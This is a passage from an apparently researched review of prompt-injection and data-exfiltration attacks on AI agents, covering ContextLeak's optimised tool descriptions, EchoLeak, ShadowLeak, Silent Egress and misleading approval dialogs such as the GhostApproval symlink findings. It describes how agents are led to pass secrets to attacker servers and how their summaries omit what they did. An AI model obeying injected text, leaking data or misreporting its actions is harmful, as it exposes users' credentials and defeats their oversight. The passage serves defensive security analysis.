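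Reading data in other services usually requires a login. A local server with full access may find a token in a configuration file and use it to log in. If it cannot reach a token, the attacker needs an agent already connected to the service, as with the WhatsApp messages. Searching the disk beforehand would not have found the redirected email, because it did not exist until the user asked the agent to write it.

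### ContextLeak and the theft of conversations

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker could get an agent to give a tool more of a conversation than tools normally receive. The theft requires three steps: the agent selects the malicious tool, the agent passes the context as arguments, and the tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker. Earlier research had covered selection and malicious code. Jia and colleagues looked for tool names and descriptions that would make an agent both select the tool and hand over the context.

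The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write the tool names and descriptions. They created 800 simulated users, each with a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five honest tools. In each of 300 training rounds, the model proposed 512 names and descriptions, and the researchers tested each proposal on an agent working for one of the simulated users. A proposal scored zero if the agent did not choose the tool. Otherwise it scored 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how closely the arguments matched the user's context. The training then made the model more likely to write the kinds of text that had scored high.

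The resulting descriptions do not order the agent to reveal anything. They present complete information as a technical requirement for a correct result.

The researchers tested the finished tools on 200 new simulated users. They measured the copied text by its edit distance, the number of words or word fragments someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the copy into the original. To get a similarity score, they divided this number by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1. An exact copy scores 1, and a ten-word copy with one wrong word scores 0.9.

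| Target | How often the agent chose the malicious tool | What it passed on when it did |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 92% | Nearly exact copy (similarity 0.99) |
| Earlier conversation | 89% | Close copy (similarity 0.85) |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 65% of the tools' names, on average |

With ToolHijacker, an earlier attack designed only to get a malicious tool selected, the agent chose that tool for 85% of users when the data to be stolen was the user's request, and the copies of the request scored 0.74. Agents evidently pass on much of a request even when nobody has optimised the description to make them do so, which makes sense because most tools need to know what the user wants. The difference was larger for the list of installed tools. ToolHijacker obtained only 29% of the names, which few legitimate tools would need.

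The descriptions also worked on six models that were not used in the training, including GPT-5.1. Agents running these models chose the malicious tool in 56% to 85% of cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more closely. Their test of a finished product gives some reason to doubt this. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials, a much lower rate than the older and smaller models. However, Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, which may partly explain the difference, since adding honest tools also weakened the attack in the simulations. When Claude Code did choose the malicious tool, it passed on most of the conversation, with a similarity of 0.77.

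In a test with 200 malicious and 200 honest tools, four programs that scan tool descriptions for malicious instructions each missed at least 97% of the malicious tools. One of them, MCPScan, was designed specifically for MCP and flagged none. Part of MCPScan inspects a tool's code, but the code in these tools was harmless. A scanner could plausibly catch the addition tool, whose description names a private key and contains a request for secrecy, but the ContextLeak descriptions read like ordinary documentation.

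Of three methods that train the agent's model to resist injected instructions, two reduced the selection rate for the user's request from 43% to 10% or less, and the third had almost no effect. All three used versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model that picked the right tool only 18% of the time even without an attack, so the results are weak evidence about models that use tools well.

The study covers a narrower theft than the addition experiment. Its simulated users had already installed the malicious tool, and the researchers measured what the agent put into the tool's arguments but did not send it to an outside address. The agent usually called the malicious tool first and stopped before opening any files or querying a database. The stolen context therefore contained the user's messages and the agent's replies, but no private keys unless someone had pasted one into the conversation. Jia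 and colleagues did not test an attack that waits for other tools' results, and leave it to future work.

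## How the data leaves the machine

To steal a secret, an attacker needs the agent to read it and then send it somewhere the attacker can read. A private key in the model's context may already have reached the model's provider, but the attacker does not have it yet.

A coding agent has to read files to be useful, but it needs to send few of them to unknown recipients, so sending is easier to restrict than reading.

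### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the three conditions that were combined in the Supabase demonstration: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any attacker-controlled text or image that can reach the model. External communication includes sending email, loading an image, and offering the user a link to click, all of which can carry data out.

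Blocking an agent's access to files does not put all private data out of its reach. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude's chat application that obtained a user's name, home city and employer. The application keeps memories of past conversations, so it had private data without opening any files.

Outsiders usually give an agent orders through untrusted content, but data can leave without it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) considers an attacker who alters an openly available model and publishes it as an assistant for some profession. When a trigger occurs, the model retrieves what the agent has stored about the user and sends it out in requests that look like ordinary searches. The attacker trained this behaviour into the model, so it does not depend on a poisoned email or web page. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also lists unintended disclosure by the model as a source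 of leaks, and no attacker was involved when the agents published their owners' screenshots on GitHub. An accidental leak becomes theft only if someone finds the data. An attacker who has not tampered with the model or the agent's software still needs untrusted content to choose which data the agent takes and where the agent sends it.

An agent may be able to send data out without a tool made for that purpose. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent wrote the stolen tokens into a support ticket. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers, uses a condition broad enough to cover this case: the agent can "change state or communicate externally". Code that the agent runs can also send the data. Willison gives the example of a software package whose test instructions include starting a second, malicious package. The agent starts it as a routine step, and it collects the data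 and sends it out.

An agent that meets all three conditions is exposed to theft, but the attack still fails if the model ignores the attacker's text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists the model's compliance with instructions in retrieved text as a separate ingredient. Better training can make models less likely to follow such instructions. Willison objects that an attacker can keep trying until something works, so a defence that stops 99% of attacks is still inadequate. He recommends removing one of the three conditions.

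Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within one session until developers can reliably detect prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. An agent may browse the web without private data and later gain access to internal systems, provided that it loses the ability to communicate externally at that moment. Any hostile text it picked up stays in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Because the limit applies per session, developers also have to consider files and notes that carry text from one session into the next.

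A malicious remote tool supplies two of the conditions by itself. Its description is untrusted content, and its arguments go to the attacker's server whenever the agent calls it. A coding agent already has the private data, so adding a single malicious server completes the trifecta, even if the agent cannot browse the web and all its other tools are safe. GitHub's official MCP server, like Supabase's, was not malicious but supplied all three conditions. It could read issues that strangers had filed, open the user's private projects and publish proposed changes. Willison reports that two researchers used it to expose the names of private projects.

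### Five ways out

The routes differ in what carries out the transfer and where the data goes first:

| Route | What carries out the transfer | Where the data goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments to a malicious tool | The agent's call to that tool | The attacker's server |
| Messages through a trusted tool | An honest email or chat service | An inbox the attacker can read |
| Writes to a shared place | An honest tool for editing or uploading | A ticket, public page or account the attacker can read |
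| Web requests | A command, browser or search tool | A web address, often the attacker's |
| Images and links that load by themselves | The application that displays the agent's output | A web address that the model wrote |

Invariant Labs' addition tool received the SSH key as an argument. Arguments can also carry conversations. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool whose description makes the model wait for a common phrase, such as an expression of thanks, and then pass on the whole conversation. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, found that the names of a tool's inputs could be enough to extract private information. They gave an addition tool extra inputs named after the information they wanted, and the model filled them in. In later tests they also obtained sensitive information through the Claude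 and ChatGPT desktop applications and Cursor. A software update cannot simply close this route, because every tool needs arguments to work.

An attacker can also have a trusted tool send the data in a message, as in Invariant Labs' experiment with the redirected email. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that Capsule Security found flaws in two products for building business agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce said it had fixed the scenario, and it made human confirmation the default when an agent acts by email. Microsoft patched its product in January 2026, but the patch reportedly did not stop all the data from getting out.

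An agent can leak data by writing it to a page the attacker can read. The security company Aikido examined agents that run automatically when someone files an issue, such as a bug report, on GitHub. In a demonstration against Google's Gemini CLI, the researchers filed an issue with hidden instructions that prompted the agent to copy secret keys into the issue's public text. Google fixed the problem within four days of the report, according to Cyber Security News. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* adds that, by Aikido's account, the weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. An agent can also send data to an attacker's account with a trusted company. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which by default could contact only approved sites. These included Anthropic's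 own file storage, so researchers had the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

Web requests carry data in their address or body. Claude Code used to run certain commands without asking because Anthropic had listed them as safe. The list was too broad, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. An attacker who got text into the agent's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that the data left in DNS requests, which a computer makes to look up a website's IP address. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025.

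Restricting which addresses an agent can open helps, but is hard to get right. Claude's chat application could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but not addresses the model composed, which could contain private data. In the July 2026 attack, a researcher found that the application would also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher's website offered a series of links, and the agent's choices among them revealed the user's details. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

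A web request may not come from the user's computer. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account, runs on OpenAI's machines. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of the request. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025.

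### EchoLeak

Applications often load images without asking the user, so an attacker may only need the model to write an image's address. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. To answer questions, Copilot searches the user's emails and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context, including emails from outside the company.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot that the security company Aim Security developed in January 2025. The attack began with an email written as if to a human colleague. Willison notes that the email touched on several common office subjects to make Copilot likely to retrieve it for an ordinary question. When the user later asked such a question, the email entered the context along with internal documents. Its instructions had Copilot put the most sensitive information in the address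 of an image in the answer. When the application tried to load the image, the request carried the information out.

Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the email did not mention an AI and passed as normal correspondence. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The application could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so the application could reach the attacker through Microsoft's computers. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email. The user would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

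Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The user still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and knew of no attack on customers.

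Reddy and Gujral consider EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. Willison disagrees that the pattern was new, and lists similar findings in other products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. His list is persuasive evidence that the basic method already existed, but EchoLeak added a chain of steps that defeated several defences in a major office product without the user clicking anything.

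Willison writes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route the data takes out, which leaves the model just as likely to follow the attacker's text. Microsoft's experience shows why such fixes may not last. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which needed one click and could take emails, files and login codes. It combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws, and used Microsoft's search engine Bing to pass on the request, much as EchoLeak had used Teams. TechRadar reports that Microsoft patched it in June 2026. Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

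Other programs also load addresses automatically. Messaging apps often fetch a linked page to show a preview, and the security company PromptArmor found that an agent's message could leak data this way before anyone clicked the link. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that such an email could contain an image from an outside server, which the mail program would request when the user opened the message. That request could carry links for downloading the user's files without a login.

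### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent sends data out while giving the user a normal answer. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and placed an invented secret in its context. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server. The researchers varied where on the page the instruction appeared and whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and they recorded every request the server received.

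The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply gave no sign of the leak, so a safety check of replies alone would have missed them.

The 88.1% includes every run in which a request reached the server, even if the request did not contain the secret. In half of the runs, the instruction asked for the whole secret in a single request. The agent contacted the server in 238 of these 240 runs, and its first request contained secret data in 96.7% of them. The other half used a more complicated instruction meant to get past filters, and the agent contacted the server in only 185 of 240 runs. It is unclear how much of the secret arrived in those runs. The paper reports a lower leak rate within the first three requests than within the first request alone, which is impossible under its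 own definition.

In a separate set of 30 runs, telling the model never to obey web content reduced the rate of contact from 100% to 66.7%. Labelling the page as untrusted data had no effect.

Lan and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the agent's context, so the agent did not have to find or open a file, and its standing instructions covered little more than how to call tools. They tested only one small model, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often today's leading agents would leak data. The result most applicable to other agents is that checking replies is a weak defence, because an agent can send data in a tool call and still write an accurate summary.

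### Permitted steps and outgoing filters

The agent has permission for each step in the theft through the addition tool, as in Microsoft's invoice example. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the user has authorised. The evidence of theft is in how the steps connect, because the agent passed the contents of a private key to a tool that had no use for them. *MCP-38* lists such chains of individually harmless tools among its threats.

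To detect the connection, a security system has to follow the data from step to step. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any call that would carry marked data to an unauthorised destination, a technique known as taint tracking. Lan and colleagues suggest marking untrusted web content instead, so that a request influenced by it needs further checks. Marking the sensitive data can also prevent accidental leaks, which involve no hostile text to mark.

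Either kind of marking is harder to maintain in an agent than in ordinary software, which copies and changes data in steps that a monitor can follow. A language model writes new text based on everything in its context. If it has read thirty invoices and then writes a paragraph, a monitor cannot easily tell which invoices influenced which words. It is safest to assume that anything the model writes after reading a secret may contain it, but blocking all of that text would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

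A simpler approach is to search outgoing data for secrets, as many companies already do with data loss prevention software. Lan and colleagues tested two such filters, one for suspicious words in web addresses and one for random-looking strings. Nothing got past either filter in 30 runs each, but they used only the plain instruction to send the whole secret at once. They claim that the more complicated version bypasses simple filters, which may be right, but they did not test it against these two.

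Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a filter against disguised data. They used an invented secret, simulated tools and GPT-4o, a model well behind today's best. A filter that searched for the exact secret stopped few attempts to send it in an altered form. An improved filter, which could reverse the alterations its designers had anticipated, blocked all attempts that used them but missed every attempt that used an alteration they had not anticipated.

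A private key is easy to identify, but much valuable data, such as a customer list or a conversation about a planned merger, looks like ordinary business text. Programs also have to send some secrets out for legitimate reasons, such as the tokens that prove their identity to online services. A filter that blocked every token would stop these programs from working, so it also has to check whether each token is going to the right destination.

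Even a filter that could identify every secret would miss data that doesn't pass through it. Network filters may not inspect MCP messages, according to *MCP-38*. A filter on a company's network would also have missed ShadowLeak, because that request came from OpenAI's machines. A request can also reveal information without containing any private text. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw that let Claude Code open any page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without permission. The site counts downloads, so an attacker could use the download counts of files they control as a signal.

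Filters are still useful against accidents and clumsy attacks. Checking the destination removes the need to recognise the data. In Rahman and Kim's tests, it blocked every attempt by design, but it also blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted addresses. OpenAI takes a similar approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. Willison, who welcomed it in June 2026, notes that malicious text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk, because it removes some of ChatGPT's functions.

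## How the displayed action differs from the executed one

When the addition tool stole the private key, the user had approved the call, but the dialog did not show the call's contents. The displayed action is what the interface shows the agent will do, and the executed action is what the computer does. The two never match completely because no dialog can describe every effect of a command.

*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) defines a harmful mismatch as one where a person approves what they understand as one operation and the product uses that approval to run a materially different one. A difference is material if it changes an effect that matters to the authorisation. Changes only to formatting, or to a field with no bearing on the decision, are immaterial. The definition excludes cases where a user sees a harmful action in full and allows it anyway.

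The dialog may misstate the action when the user reads it, or the action may change afterward. In Kumar's tests of Agno AgentOS, a platform for running agents, the dialog accurately showed a mock transfer of 20 units to a known supplier, and an administrator approved it. A user without authority to approve transfers then changed the pending request, and the platform sent 2,000 units to a different destination.

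Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security notices about flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover the executed effect even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts it depended on had changed. Seventeen notices are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that an attacker often does not need to change anything after the approval.

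These products lacked a property that *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls Consent Integrity. A system has it if the user sees a truthful account of the real action, the agent cannot tamper with the dialog or answer it, and the approval is valid for that action only. Products can fail to provide it in at least five ways.

### The description shown is not the text the model reads

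A user often makes the first decision about a tool when connecting its server, based on the name and description the client displays. The model receives the server's full text, but Invariant Labs found in 2025 that users typically saw a simplified version. The passage about the private key in the addition tool's description would therefore not have appeared on their screens.

A client could display the whole definition instead. In a July 2026 study, Rashidi examined whether that would be enough, using a malicious server and a test client connected over real MCP. The study tested eight techniques for getting an attacker's text to the model. Three used the tool's main description, two used its input fields, one used its name, and one used an error message. The eighth was a rug pull.

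All eight techniques delivered the text in the form that a client puts into the model's context. The study also ran the texts through a simple filter of the kind some MCP products use. The filter flagged a text only if it contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive word such as "password". It correctly passed 25 ordinary tool descriptions but missed four of the eight techniques. One put a request for the whole conversation, including any credentials, in an input field's description, worded like a normal condition for using the tool. Another set an input's default value so that a test runner would start without its sandbox. A third gave malicious tools the same names as trusted ones, which requires no instruction. The fourth wrote the instruction in invisible characters.

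Only this last technique also hid the text from a human reviewer. Some valid characters have no shape in common fonts, so the screen shows nothing, not even an empty box. The client still passes them to the model. In Rashidi's example, a reviewer would see only a short statement that the tool formats code.

The results were identical with three Python libraries for building MCP servers. This rules out a bug in how one library manages tools, but the agreement is less significant than it seems. Two of the libraries belong to the same official software kit, the third uses that kit's message formats, and there is no reason for any of them to alter the text a server's author writes.

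Rashidi did not test whether any model obeyed the instructions or could interpret the invisible characters. The study also did not include any commercial product's dialog. Its "human review" was a program that removed the invisible characters and checked whether the attacker's text was still there, so it did not measure what people notice. The study counted seven techniques as visible because their text appeared somewhere in the displayed definition, however easy it was to miss.

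Rashidi knows of no mainstream client that makes such characters visible, but a client that replaced each one with a marker would defeat this technique. An attacker needs the technique only against clients that display the full tool definition, because a client that shows only the tool's name also hides instructions written in plain English.

### The dialog leaves out part of the call

Users can't see from even an accurate tool description what data a particular call will send, so some clients require approval again before each call. In Invariant Labs' demonstration with the addition tool, Cursor did this with a dialog that showed a short summary and the tool's name. The user could switch to an extended view, but it didn't show the full input either and completely hid the SSH key, so even a user who checked would have seen no sign of the theft.

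Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes a different failure of the same dialog, from the demonstration in which a malicious server obtained a user's WhatsApp messages. This time Cursor did display the arguments of the call, which included a recipient's number and the text of a message. The malicious description had made the agent add the stolen messages to that text, too far to the right to be visible in the dialog. Because Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, the user saw the greeting "Hi!" with no indication that the line continued.

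An attentive user might have noticed the unfamiliar phone number. Nothing else on the screen was suspicious, although the dialog contained the complete message.

Cursor's dialog left out the SSH key, which would have been visible if the dialog had displayed the full input. The WhatsApp messages were in the dialog but hidden by its layout, so the dialog also needed to make clear that there was more to read. Willison advises client makers not to hide scrollbars. He adds that an agent can encode the data before sending it, and the user might then see all of it without recognizing what it is.

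Both demonstrations date from April 2025 and do not show how Cursor's dialog works now. Other software had a similar flaw in 2026. Kumar tested version 2026.2.23 of the agent OpenClaw, whose approval view showed only part of a command. In all three trials, OpenClaw ran the whole command after approval, including an action that the view had left out. The next release compared the displayed text with the complete command and, in all three trials, refused to run the command because the two did not match. In these tests, it still ran legitimate commands whose displayed text matched.

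Kumar also tried to alter approved calls in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, but the kit blocked the altered call in all six trials. The tests show how the software handles an approval, but not how common the flaws are, because Kumar chose the products to cover different designs, or what a person would have noticed, because a script gave the approvals.

### The file named is not the file touched

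An approval dialog can show a tool call in full and still mislead the user, because the computer works out what each name in the call refers to when the call runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes how an approved call can have a different effect if, for example, a database query is evaluated again or a name now points to something else.

The file name a user sees may not identify the file an agent opens, because the name may belong to a symbolic link. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another file, and a program that opens the link normally gets the other file. Developers use links for good reasons, such as letting two projects share one settings file. But whoever prepares a project chooses each link's name and target, so a link that looks like an ordinary project file may lead to a private file elsewhere on the user's computer.

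*GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, describes tests of six coding assistants on projects that contained such links. Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf all followed a link and changed a file outside the project. Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions, and so has an interest in how its competitors fare in the comparison. However, Wiz rated the flaw in Google's own product as critical.

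Three of the assistants asked for approval before the change. Claude Code asked whether to edit "project_settings.json", which was the name of the link. Cursor previewed the edit under the same name, and Antigravity's permission dialog showed the link's path instead of its target's.

In Cursor and Antigravity, the change went into the file that lists which SSH keys may log in to the user's machine. An attacker whose key is on that list can log in without a password if the machine accepts SSH connections from outside. In Claude Code, the link led to a configuration file for the user's command line. According to Wiz, the agent had recognised this in its reasoning before the user saw the prompt, but the prompt did not mention it.

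Wiz classifies the flaw under two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. CWE-61 covers programs that follow a link to a file they should not touch, and CWE-451 covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information. Neither is specific to AI, and the two have different remedies. A program can avoid CWE-61 by not following links that lead out of the project. If there is a good reason to follow them, it can still avoid CWE-451 by showing the user where the change will go.

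The added SSH key would let an attacker log in and copy files, but changing a file does not itself disclose a secret. Only one of the GhostApproval findings shows an assistant reading a secret. Wiz's researchers linked a project file to a file of fake AWS credentials outside the project, then asked Augment about AWS keys in the project. Augment opened the file without asking for permission and displayed the credentials in the chat. This was unauthorised reading but not yet exfiltration, because the credentials were not sent to an attacker's server.

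Claude Code had an older flaw, fixed in version 1.0.120, that involved links to files. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail*, the agent could still reach a file through a link after the user had explicitly denied it access, because the rule applied to the file's name and the link had a different name.

An approved command name can run a different program from the one the user expects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested Claude Code 2.1.197 with no attacker and no injected text. A permission rule allowed a standard command for displaying files, but the test machine had another program with the same name and found that one first. In all 20 runs, the approved command started the wrong program, which altered a file.

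In another of Wang's tests, the rule allowed one exact command for saving work in a project's version history. The project's settings added every changed file to each save, so in 9 of 20 runs the saved version included an edit that was not specified in the command. Most of the other runs failed because the agent tried a narrower command, which the rule did not cover.

These tests show that a mismatch can arise from how a computer or project is set up, even when the agent behaves well. But Wang built the test environments to produce mismatches, and warns that the rates do not predict how often they occur elsewhere. The permissions also came from rules written in advance, so no user read a dialog during the runs.

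### The agent's own account leaves the action out

Besides the approval dialog, users rely on what the agent writes, such as its progress notes and closing message. Weng argues that the dialog belongs in the same category because the agent writes the summary that the user approves. An agent controlled by an attacker can describe a harmless action and do something else.

Current products differ in whether their approval dialogs show the agent's own words. The dialogs in Cursor and Antigravity showed a file path, which misled the user even though the agent made no false statement. In Claude Code, the model supplies a short description with each shell command, and the approval prompt can display it.

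Wang checked whether this description mentioned the file that the command touched. In 2 of 20 runs it did not, although nobody had told the agent to hide anything. The check looked only for parts of the file's name, so it is a rough measure of whether a reader would be misled. A description can name the file and still give a false impression of what the command will do to it.

An attacker can deliberately cause this omission. In Invariant Labs' experiment with the redirected email, the agent did not mention the changed recipient, so a user who read all its messages but not the arguments of the tool call would have thought the email had gone to the right person. Successful attacks on the eBay researchers' agent were usually not visible in its final reply either.

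An agent can also give a wrong account because it lacks the facts. In one of Wang's runs with the misleading program name, the model declined to make any change, writing that it would be improper to use permission to read files as a way to change them. By then, the command for displaying a file had already started the other program, which had made the change. The agent's account was false, though sincere as far as the record shows.

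In the Claude Code test, by contrast, the dialog was misleading even though the agent's reasoning was correct. The operating system is still a better source than that reasoning for the link destination shown in the dialog, because it can report where a link leads without involving the model. An attacker who can influence the agent can also influence its reasoning.

### The question comes after the deed

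Three of the assistants in Wiz's tests changed the file before the user could refuse. Amazon Q wrote the change and then offered an Undo option. Windsurf also wrote to disk first, then displayed Accept and Reject buttons. Augment neither asked beforehand nor offered to undo the change.

A more accurate dialog would not have prevented these changes. The attacker's SSH key was already authorized for login when the Windsurf user saw the buttons. The labels are also misleading, since "Accept" suggests that nothing has happened yet.

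Letting an agent edit files before asking for approval suits much of a programmer's work. A developer may want to see the finished edit, and perhaps run the program, before deciding whether to keep it. If the edit is bad, the old version is easy to restore. This approach works as long as the effects stay inside the project's files.

Undoing the action when the user clicks Reject does not work for an added SSH key, because an attacker can log in before the click. Removing the key afterwards prevents further logins with it but does not recover anything the attacker has copied. Undo also cannot help once an agent has sent a password to someone else. The user can prevent the harm from these actions only if the program waits for an answer before acting.

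### How the vendors responded

Wiz reported its findings to the six makers in February and March 2026 and published them on 8 July. By then three had released fixes:

| Assistant | What the user saw | When the assistant changed the file | Maker's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option | Before the option appeared | Fixed in May |
| Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed in May |
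| Augment | No dialog | Without asking | Acknowledged the report, no fix |
| Claude Code | A question naming the link | After approval | Rejected the report, though later versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A preview naming the link | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged the report, no fix |

Amazon's fix reaches most users through an automatic update. Amazon and Cursor also have entries for the flaw in the public vulnerability register, and Google was still considering one. Augment had known about the reading flaw for almost five months when the report came out. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that the makers of Augment and Windsurf stopped responding, which left their users potentially exposed.

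Anthropic answered within a day that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks that a product's makers commit to defending against. Its reasons were that the user has to confirm that they trust the folder containing the malicious link before a session starts, and that in the reported scenario the user also explicitly confirms a permission prompt inside that folder. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative".

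Wiz replies that consent is meaningless if the prompt names one file and the agent changes another. Anthropic's first reply does not contradict Wiz's account of what the prompt displayed. Whether the user is still responsible for such an approval is a separate dispute.

In a further statement to Wiz on 7 July, Anthropic said it had added a warning about symbolic links to the dialog for editing and writing files in version 2.1.32, which shipped on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It said it had done so on its own initiative after an internal review. It also said its earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from the system that sorts incoming reports. SecurityWeek also reports Anthropic's position that its protections predate Wiz's report.

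The dates are hard to reconcile with the test. Wiz lists 2.1.42 as the affected version of Claude Code. That version is later than 2.1.32, so it should have had the warning, yet the only file named in the prompt Wiz describes was "project_settings.json". According to Wiz, versions from 2.1.173 onwards work out where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Both accounts could be true if the February warning covered some links but not those in the test, but neither company gives that explanation.

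*SymJack* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, gives a third date for the warning, reporting none in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code and a partial one in 2.1.129. The company tested files copied with shell commands, which have their own approval prompt, so its results do not establish when the warning for ordinary edits appeared. The article says that the improved prompt shows the real destination, but its detailed comparison of the two versions shows that, for one configuration file, the new warning still named the link and not the target.

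Adversa AI reported similar behaviour in six command-line agents, and most of the vendors refused the report. Google and OpenAI regarded the user's explicit approval as intended behaviour, and Google described the scenario as users attacking themselves. Cursor declined the report as a duplicate of an existing one about links. Anthropic rejected it as out of scope, and xAI and GitHub had not replied when the article appeared. Google rejected the report on the command-line version of Antigravity but, at about the same time, fixed the flaw that Wiz had found in Antigravity. The same company may therefore treat one misleading path as a vulnerability and another as the user's own decision.

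### Useful summaries and misleading ones

Every approval dialog is a summary, and a full account of an action would often be unreadable. A summary is misleading when it omits something that would have changed the user's decision. For example, a dialog for sending an email can leave out the technical headers, but it needs to show the recipient's address.

A developer who designs a dialog cannot ask each user in advance which facts would matter. Weng offers a list of facts that a truthful dialog has to show:

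- Whether the action sends anything over the network, and where
- Whether it runs code from the network
- Whether it reads credentials
- Whether it destroys something irreversibly
- Whether it gains additional privileges
- Whether it writes outside the project

Nearly all the thefts and misdirected writes in these demonstrations would have triggered at least one item. For instance, the stolen WhatsApp messages were not credentials, but they went out over the network.

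Such a list still needs judgement. In one of Wang's experiments, a rule allowed the agent to run a project's tests, and in all 20 runs the test program opened a planted file that the rule did not mention. Wang counts all 20 as mismatches. But test programs open files all the time, and few developers would want to approve each one. Leaving a file of sample data out of the dialog is good design, but many users would want to know if the file held a live database password.

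Showing more text does not solve the problem either. The dialog included the WhatsApp messages, but they were off-screen, and a private key in the middle of several pages of arguments would be almost as easy to miss.

Sometimes the display omits the steps that came before the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a reviewer has to know what they originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. It finds that conventional prompts show only the second of these, and only in part. In Microsoft's invoice example, a truthful description of the bank-details check alone would have left out the invoices the agent had just collected.

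The same paper recommends that a dialog take the tool, the data and the recipient from a monitor's record of the action, not from the agent's paraphrase. For the addition call, such a dialog could have left out both numbers and the whole tool description, as long as it told the user that the call would send a private SSH key to the tool's server.

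## What a user's approval authorises

Several makers of coding agents have answered reports of misleading dialogs by pointing to the user's approval. Anthropic's first reply about GhostApproval was that the user had trusted the folder and confirmed the prompt. Google and OpenAI gave Adversa AI a similar answer. The reasoning is that the user approved the action and therefore authorised it, which holds only if four things are true:

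- The user saw the action.
- The user read what the dialog displayed.
- The user understood what the action would do.
- The computer did what the user had approved.

### The case for holding users responsible

Before an agent hands over a private key, its user has usually chosen the tool, trusted the folder and approved the call. The user could have declined at each step, and the agent's maker had no part in choosing a server written by a stranger.

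The user also knows things that the maker cannot. An agent that reads a private key may be helping a thief or fixing a login problem at the user's request. An agent that refused in both cases would be useless to anyone who administers servers, so at some point the software has to rely on the user's decision. If the user later regrets that decision, calling it a flaw in the product seems unfair. Kumar's definition of a harmful mismatch also excludes such cases.

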